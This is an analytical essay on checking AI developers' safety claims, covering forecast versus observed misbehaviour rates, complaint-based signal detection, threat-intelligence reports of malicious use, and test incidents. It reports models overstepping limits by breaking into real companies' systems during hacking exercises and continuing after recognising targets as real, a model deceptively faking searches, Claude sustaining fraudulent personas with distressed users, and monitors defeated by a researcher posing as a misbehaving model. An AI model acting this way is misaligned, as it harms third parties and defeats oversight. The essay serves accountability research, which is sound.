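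OpenAI also reported that, in a set of difficult conversations about mental health, its newest version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests until October, seven months after the complaint from Utah. It does not mention the FTC complaints, so they may have played no part in that decision, but anyone who had read them in the spring would have known to test for these problems.

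OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its models were already handling badly, so the 73% failure rate on the mental health test does not mean that 73% of ordinary conversations about mental health went wrong. Improvement on such tests may not carry over fully to real use either. Failures on the mental health test fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the test and about 80% in real traffic. For self-harm and suicide, the drops were similar, at 61% on the test and 65% in real traffic. OpenAI published no absolute rate of bad replies in real use at that time, so nobody outside the company could work out how many people had received one.

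### Predicted and observed rates

OpenAI did publish such rates in 2026, along with forecasts of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted the bad replies. After the release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compared the two rates.

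They forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Type of misbehaviour | Predicted | Observed | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
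| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a minor deception, but a developer that relied on the forecast would have understated its frequency by a factor of 21. The threefold error on emotional reliance matters more here, because users had complained about that harm. Across eleven categories of prohibited content, the observed rate was higher than the forecast in eight, lower in two and the same in one.

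OpenAI registered one set of forecasts before the launch, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on April 20, after the launch. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team could not have fitted the forecasts to them.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across several releases was fairly small, a factor of 1.5. Yet for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better than that assumption where rates had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

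Conventional tests can be worse than simulation at predicting how a model's failure rates will change in real use. OpenAI's system cards report results on difficult prompts that had already tripped up earlier models. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but in real use, prohibited sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Where rates had changed by at least half, predictions based on these prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while predictions from simulation were right 92% of the time on the same categories.

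Complaints might reveal failures that simulation misses. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure in one message per million would still occur 1,000 times in a billion messages, and any of the people affected could report it. The researchers also grade one reply at a time, whereas the Virginia complaint describes a belief that built up over weeks. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but only in preliminary experiments. Their sample also excluded business customers and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

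Outsiders generally cannot see real users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, so they cannot run the best version of this check. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the check was still accurate enough to catch a large understatement.

### How medicine regulators find a signal

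Drug regulators have long worked with complaints that are incomplete, unverified and hard to compare with the number of people exposed. In the United States, manufacturers must report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Researchers search these reports for side effects that are reported unexpectedly often for one drug.

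A basic tool for this is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It measures whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others:

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

Here *a* is the number of reports about the product that mention the event, and *b* is the number that do not. *c* and *d* are the corresponding counts for the comparison products.

Take two invented chatbots. Chatbot A has drawn 400 complaints, of which 40 allege that it encouraged a delusion. Chatbot B has drawn 1,000, of which 25 make the same allegation. The ratio is

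(40/400) / (25/1,000) = 0.10 / 0.025 = 4.

Delusions make up four times as large a share of the complaints about chatbot A as of the other complaints. A common screening rule requires at least three reports, a ratio between the two shares of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (which measures how poorly chance explains the difference) of at least 4. Chatbot A easily meets these thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 36, so a regulator would investigate.

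The ratio is convenient because it can be calculated without knowing the number of users, but this also means it cannot measure risk. If A has 200 million users and B has 20 million, A has received 0.2 complaints about delusions per million users and B has received 1.25. The ratio singles out A even though such complaints are about six times as common among B's users.

It is also easy to distort. Each row below changes one thing about the original example, and in none of them does either chatbot become more or less likely to encourage delusions:

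| What happens | Delusion complaints about A | Delusion complaints about B | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 of 400 | 25 of 1,000 | 4.0 |
| News about A prompts 60 people to report old cases | 100 of 460 | 25 of 1,000 | 8.7 |
| News about B prompts 60 people to report old cases | 40 of 400 | 85 of 1,060 | 1.25 |
| A billing fault at A brings 1,200 other complaints | 40 of 1,600 | 25 of 1,000 | 1.0 |

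Publicity about A more than doubles the ratio, and publicity about B almost hides the signal. The billing fault hides it completely. This is a real risk in data like the FTC's, which includes complaints about both subscriptions and psychosis. Comparing a product with many others makes the ratio less sensitive to news about any one of them. Investigators can also exclude billing complaints and check whether the ratio was already high before the first news story.

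Investigators can also compare the number of reports with the number of cases expected anyway. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, which appeared more often than expected in reports about COVID-19 vaccines. For chatbots, this would require knowing how many people used a given model and how many of them would have become delusional without it. OpenAI's weekly estimates cannot provide the second number because they cover people who were already using ChatGPT.

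### Proposals for a reporting system

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University propose a reporting system for AI modelled on those for medicine, transport and cybersecurity. It would legally require developers to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Users and businesses that build on the models could report other harms voluntarily. The researchers keep the legal duty narrow because vague or broad rules tend to overwhelm an agency with reports of little value.

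To overcome companies' fear of lawsuits and penalties, the proposal would protect those that report promptly and honestly, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Similarly, pilots who report a mistake to a system run by NASA receive some immunity from penalties such as losing their licence. Existing agencies would handle the reports in their own fields, so a report about a faulty AI medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration. Independent researchers would get access to anonymised data. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter brief on the proposal, argues that the system could start small and would not need a new agency.

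Gailmard and colleagues accept that the reports would still need a denominator, so their system would be much more useful for testing rate claims if developers also had to disclose usage. People also have to recognise a harmful event to report it, and someone whom a chatbot has convinced that they are under surveillance may not be able to; in the Utah case, it was the mother who complained.

Dai and colleagues propose a reporting system in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could describe a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern appeared. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organisation. For ChatGPT, they imagine that a cluster of reports about dangerous sycophancy would lead OpenAI to restore the previous model. That is roughly what happened in April 2025, but a standing system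 could also catch problems too subtle or too private to spread online.

### Unverified and easily inflated

The main objection to relying on complaints is that anyone can make one. Some of those that Gizmodo printed rely on ChatGPT's statements as evidence. One consumer reported that the chatbot had admitted to being programmed to deceive users, but a model can produce such an admission whether or not it is true. Another consumer called their complaint "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT may have helped to write it. These users may still have been harmed, but such details make it harder to tell what happened.

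AI also makes complaints much easier to file. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had increased fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI to write them rather than to bad actors. The explanation is plausible, though the article is a weak source for the figure. If the explanation is right, a complaint count could multiply without a change in the underlying harm. Many of the new complaints might be valid ones that were previously too much trouble to write, in which case the older count was too low.

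This objection applies much more to counting complaints than to reading them. A single accurate complaint can reveal a type of failure that nobody had tested for, even if many other complaints are false. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses them to decide where to direct its investigators. In September 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a reported FTC investigation of the two companies. An agency that can demand company records can learn more than the complainant reported.

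The best way to check a complaint about a chatbot is usually to read the conversation. The developer may still have a record of the chatbot's replies, whereas a patient who reports a side effect can seldom prove what the drug did. Dai and colleagues suggest that reports about ChatGPT should include the transcript. OpenAI could match it to its logs, confirm which model wrote the replies, and search for similar conversations. An outside administrator would need OpenAI's help to do the same, because users can edit a transcript before they submit it.

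## What do developers' own reports of malicious use reveal?

Someone who successfully uses a chatbot to commit a crime has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved, but the developer can often see both the requests and the replies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish threat-intelligence reports about malicious users they have found, many of whom they caught on their own products and banned. These reports are mostly useful for testing claims about safeguards, because they can show who got past a protection and what they did next, though each company chooses which cases to publish.

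### How a case gets into a report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its team handles malicious use. A case can begin with an automated tool, enforcement staff, a tip from a partner or public information. Investigators read the activity to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies. It shares the findings with governments, partners or the public "when relevant".

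Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat-intelligence report for September, describes a case that began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Investigators looked further because the application named a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies, but the platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and stressed that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

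Misuse can go unreported because detection tools miss it, investigators lack time, or the evidence is too thin to support a conclusion. Someone then chooses which of the remaining cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified, so they cannot show how common misuse is.

### From assistant to orchestrator

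The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation here means a competitor training its own model on another model's answers without permission.

The main trend in the cyber cases is that attackers use AI to carry out parts of their attacks, not just to advise on them. It goes back to an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a group that Anthropic suspected was state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for large parts of its attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. By September 2026, Anthropic was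 finding the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations it describes, AI executed or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen.

One of those operations targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that ties the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The attacker used AI at every stage, and its human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The attacker took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

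A very different case involved a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, for tasks such as video calls. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but carried on anyway. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so a safety test that grades one conversation at a time would probably have missed the fraud, which was visible only to someone who could see the whole operation.

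The cases show that attackers can hand over large parts of an operation to a model, but Anthropic chose them partly for their novelty, so they are not evidence that most attackers do this. Guru and colleagues examined a much broader group of banned accounts and found that 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already entered. Their data ends in March 2026, so these percentages may have changed since.

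Greater autonomy does not always mean greater harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. At the other extreme, a French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers.

### No cyber misuse found on the strongest models

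The attackers in these cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's less powerful lines of models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and points out that safeguards greatly reduce what these two models can do in a cyberattack. Across all seven areas, the only misuse of either model it found was one case of distillation. The findings matter because Anthropic's decision to offer Fable to everyone depends on those safeguards.

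Attackers would still try to get past working safeguards, so a developer would see blocked requests, accounts banned after failed attempts, and attackers switching to weaker models. There is some evidence of this in biology. A researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models. A count of blocked cyber requests on Fable, and of the users who then switched to Opus, would be similar evidence for the claim about hacking.

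If detection had failed, Anthropic would also have found nothing. The evidence would be somewhere else, such as on a victim's computers or an attacker's server. Anthropic's monitoring has known gaps. Some services operate under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic does not keep the content of their conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its activity, and its users kept reaching Claude this way after the bans. An attacker with stolen credentials can also look like the customer who owns them.

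A third possibility is that attackers had little opportunity or need to use these models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, four months into the period, and only to a small set of customers. An attacker who could do what they wanted with Opus had little reason to try to get past Fable's safeguards. At least one criminal did want something better, and tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

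How much the finding should reassure anyone depends on how good Anthropic is at catching this kind of misuse. Suppose that 20 cyber operations had used Fable or Mythos, and that Anthropic had an independent 10% chance of noticing each one. The probability of noticing none would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If investigators had a 2% chance of noticing each of 20 operations, the chance that they would miss all of them would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so finding no cases would be very weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic could estimate the real detection rate by having testers run mock operations on Fable without warning the investigators, then counting how many the investigators found.

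In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic similarly reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The two statements are not independent confirmation, because the same company did both searches and may have had the same blind spots in each. They also concern different versions, since Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, after the period covered by the threat-intelligence report.

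### Did misuse get worse, or did detection get better?

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify what the user had done. The researchers summarised each account and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations.

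Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The researchers add these components; multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. They acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed, so a rise in the average score does not necessarily mean a rise in damage.

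The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

It is possible to work out how much better detection would have to be. In odds, the share rose from 0.50 to 1.28, or about two and a half times. The odds in the study depend on two things:

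observed odds = true odds × (chance that a higher-risk account enters the study ÷ chance that a low-risk account does).

If the true mix of accounts stayed the same, the ratio in brackets must have risen by a factor of about 2.5. Smaller improvements would explain part of the change. For simplicity, the table assumes that the first-half figure was accurate.

| Rise in the chance of including a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one | True share at medium risk or higher in the second half |
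|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 1.5 times | 46% |
| 2 times | 39% |
| 2.5 times | 34% |

An improvement of 2.5 times is large but possible in a year when Anthropic was building up this kind of work. Investigators who had learned to recognise serious attackers would catch more of them and write fuller summaries, and accounts with fuller summaries were more likely to qualify for the study. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change to the classifiers could lead to different ratings for accounts that behaved the same way.

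Other results suggest some of the increase is real. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. If investigators had been recording more about each account, that number would probably have risen. The mix of techniques also shifted modestly from preparing tools towards working inside a victim's network, although better detection of serious attackers could also explain this shift.

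Anthropic could settle much of this by running its current detection tools on the older records and rescoring both halves. Comparisons with later years will be harder because the company has since used the study to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users. High-risk accounts may now make up a growing share of those it bans even if attackers' behavior stays the same.

### Known methods, used faster

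OpenAI and Google have mostly found attackers using AI to do familiar things more efficiently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes users who added AI to their existing work, including a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that wanted fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that malicious users typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several companies' models.

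OpenAI's report of October 2026 fits this pattern. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to help run the campaign, but much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

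Google's conclusions have been more dramatic, but they have fluctuated. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. The February 2026 edition again emphasised productivity gains. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use and reporting the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about it. In September, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thought that every attacker was now using AI in some capacity and benefiting from it. If he is right, the number of attacks that involve AI will soon be almost the same as the total number of attacks.

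The November 2026 edition contained the strongest claim so far. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Whether this was a first depends on the definition of "fully automated", since Anthropic had already described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, though people still chose the targets. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some of the exploits AI wrote for such tools did not work. Hultquist told Matthews that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale".

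In September, Anthropic similarly concluded that none of the cyber operations it described depended on a wholly new technique. That is fairly strong evidence, because Anthropic had picked its most novel cases. But detection tools and investigators are better at recognising familiar methods, so the finding may partly reflect what they can detect.

Attackers can also use familiar methods on newly discovered flaws. In one of Anthropic's cases, a politically motivated hacker exploited a previously undocumented weakness on at least four websites. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count isn't limited to attacks that used AI, so it cannot show how much of the increase was due to AI.

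### What capability tests could miss

The reports show attackers mostly speeding up known methods, which can still increase the damage they do. An attack that takes a tenth of the labour can be worth trying on many more victims, even if each attempt is no more sophisticated. Anthropic describes break-ins that took two to three hours, and individuals who handled dozens of victims in parallel. A developer could truthfully state in a system card that its model gives attackers no new abilities, and readers could still underestimate the damage.

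The November 2025 espionage campaign points to another weakness in capability tests. Guru and colleagues gave the group behind it the maximum risk score of 100, although the group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out because of the software it had built around Claude, which let the model link the stages of an attack and make decisions along the way. Testers who measured the model's skill at each task separately could have scored every task accurately and still underestimated what a determined group could do with it.

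Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that real networks are more complex than test environments and have people defending them. By 2026 Anthropic was not playing down its newest models' hacking skills. Guru and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Compared with that description, the misuse reports suggest that attackers are some way behind what the best models can do, perhaps because they cannot get access to those models.

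In biology, Anthropic's findings are closer to its test results. Anthropic had concluded from its evaluations that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In the bird-flu case, it judged that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and planning. Anthropic made both judgements itself, so their agreement is weak confirmation that the evaluations were right. It no longer gives the same assurance about its current models. In another case, a user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the work focused on weakening the virus.

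### Who chooses, who benefits and who is out of view

The reports give many counts but few of the totals needed to turn them into rates. Anthropic reported that Alibaba used Claude for more than 151 million exchanges in a distillation campaign between May and July 2026. That figure measures the size of one campaign, not the share of Claude's users who are malicious. Anthropic came closer to a systematic sample when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. If Anthropic published how many had that potential and repeated the search every few months using the same method, outsiders could follow a trend.

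A company may also benefit from what it publishes, whether the news is alarming or reassuring. Google's announcement of its November report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes a Google product for defending against such attacks. Anthropic's account of distillation by Chinese competitors supports its case against them. Anthropic also concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which is how it already sells Mythos. The absence of cyber misuse on Fable makes Fable's public release look justified. The findings may still be true, but readers have a reason to ask what the companies left out.

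Readers can trust details more when they embarrass the company. Anthropic had little to gain by revealing that Claude kept up a romantic persona with people in distress, or that a banned operator regained access within days. Such admissions are some of the reports' best evidence of where safeguards fail.

Even a completely candid developer cannot report misuse it has no record of, and it has no record of what people do with open-weight models they download and run on their own computers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources of information about how attackers use AI, and judges developers' usage logs to be the clearest and most detailed. But it expects attackers to leave developers' services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards get too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The last condition may already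 be true for many attackers, since so much of their work uses known methods.

This makes a fall in the number of cases difficult to interpret. Better safeguards would drive attackers away from Claude or ChatGPT, and the company would then find less misuse. Some attackers would give up, while others would switch to a model that nobody monitors. The company's claim about its own safeguards might be correct in either case, but its reports would no longer be a good guide to how much harm attackers were doing with AI.

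### What only the developer could find

The best reply to these objections is that the public would know far less without the reports. A victim of the dating apps saw a single conversation, and a journalist could have exposed the apps without learning which model they used. Anthropic could count the personas and read the instructions the studio gave them. In influence operations, it can sometimes find the people involved while they are still planning, before a social network has anything to remove. Anthropic also believes it was the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development.

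Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that supports part of a developer's report. The essay cites Gambit Security, which gained access to an attacker's servers and recovered the project files and instructions for Claude Code. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published its own account of a method used in the espionage operation against Ukraine. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an influence operation in the Central African Republic. These cases deserve more confidence than those for which one company is the only source.

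Developers also depend on one another to see the whole of an operation. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and images, so none of the companies could see the full operation in its own logs. The fully automated attacker that Google reported combined commercial models with models running on the attacker's own machines, and Google learned of it from an exposed server. The essay proposes a public-interest exchange in which AI developers, cloud companies and others would pool what they know about such attacks, so that investigators could match evidence from different sources. Governments would set up the exchange and also collect their own evidence, which would make the public less dependent on what each company chooses to share.

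## Have incidents shown that a developer's risk claims were too low?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI had described a small version of the same behaviour in 2024. Five months before the disclosures, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". The break-ins led it to change that rating. None of them was a catastrophe, so they could not refute a claim about catastrophic risk outright, but they could still expose faults in the reasoning behind it.

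### Anthropic's ratings in February

In February 2026, Anthropic published the first risk report under the current version of its safety policy. It rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Source of risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

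Sabotage here means that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. The February definition covered models that pursued dangerous goals and models that made honest mistakes where the stakes were high. By April, Anthropic had dropped honest mistakes from the scope of its assessment. The February definition would have covered a model that attacked a real company because it wrongly believed the company was fictional more easily than the April one.

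Anthropic set out the argument in a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The company made four main claims. It said that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals and that its tests had found no sign of them. It also said that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that the model's limited ability to plan in secret made ambitious actions very difficult under the company's monitoring.

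### METR's agreement in March

METR reviewed this argument in March, using an unredacted copy of the report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepts the rating but finds significant problems in the reasoning. METR was uncertain about the third claim, that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals. The model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the results, and METR knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there could be more undetected misbehaviour. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, and relied mainly on a small survey of employees.

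METR also complained that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a standard, nobody could say in advance which incidents would count against the claim. This complaint became important later in the year.

METR added that it would have been less confident in the rating if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This description of public use was fair, but in January an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into the systems of real organisations during a test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so METR could not have considered it in March, and more public use without incidents would not have revealed it.

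### Three break-ins disclosed in July

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, involving six runs. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

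| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | No |
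| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first explanation was fairly reassuring. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its own prompt had misled Claude about the internet connection. The newest of the three models was also the only one to stop, which was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but Anthropic warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

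The behaviour occurred in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, which would fit a claim that it occurs in fewer than 0.01% of runs. But that total includes runs in which Claude had no difficulty with its task and no reason to look elsewhere. When Anthropic later simulated an exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke bad behaviour, so the true rate under similar conditions could be much lower. Even so, a low average rate can hide a high rate in a particular situation, and customers may encounter that situation more often than testers do.

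### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The decision was controversial inside the company, according to Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages when it reviewed a draft for Anthropic.

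The Next Web took this to mean that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence, but the two are hard to separate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument for safety is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. Someone who is 99% sure that the argument is sound should put the overall chance at

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002,

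or about 1 in 5,000. If a run of incidents lowers that confidence to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.0011, or 1 in 900. The argument is the same as before, and it still supports a low figure if it is sound. The incidents have made it less certain that it is sound, which is a kind of evidence about the risk.

Mowshowitz agreed with "low" on roughly these grounds. Even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's central claims, he would have wanted the higher rating because the argument as a whole might be wrong. His sharpest criticism concerned the assumption that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The company had not noticed the three break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure made it look. (He also wrote that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times, but that is the number of runs Anthropic reviewed.)

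There was already some reason to doubt the monitoring. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, and the exercise did not show that any model had done it.

Outsiders could not fully judge whether the older rating was still defensible. In its review of the draft report, Mythos 5 objected that Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that the model described as among the most informative about alignment. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version, and that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

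### The September reassessment

By the end of August, Anthropic no longer treated the break-ins as mainly an operational problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

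In September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis and withdrew the July explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote in its reasoning. To test the original inference, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence available to them. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, stronger signs that the systems were real should have made it stop. Those signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

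The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model had looked the best behaved in July because it stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. After the reruns, Anthropic had much less reason to be reassured by the comparison between older and newer models.

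Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested Claude on a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Its system cards had described milder versions of both faults, including a case in which Claude Fable 5 found excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business. Readers of the cards could have learned that Claude sometimes reasons this way, but not that it might attack real companies for hours.

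A decision during the training of Mythos 5 shows how the audits could mislead. Anthropic trained one version with a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version, which employees found much more usable. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. As OpenAI had done with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, Anthropic gave more weight to evidence that people preferred the product than to a weak warning sign.

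### A fourth incident and a much larger search

Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and one of those transcripts recorded the attack by the early version of Opus 4.6. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore improved the record before the investigation began.

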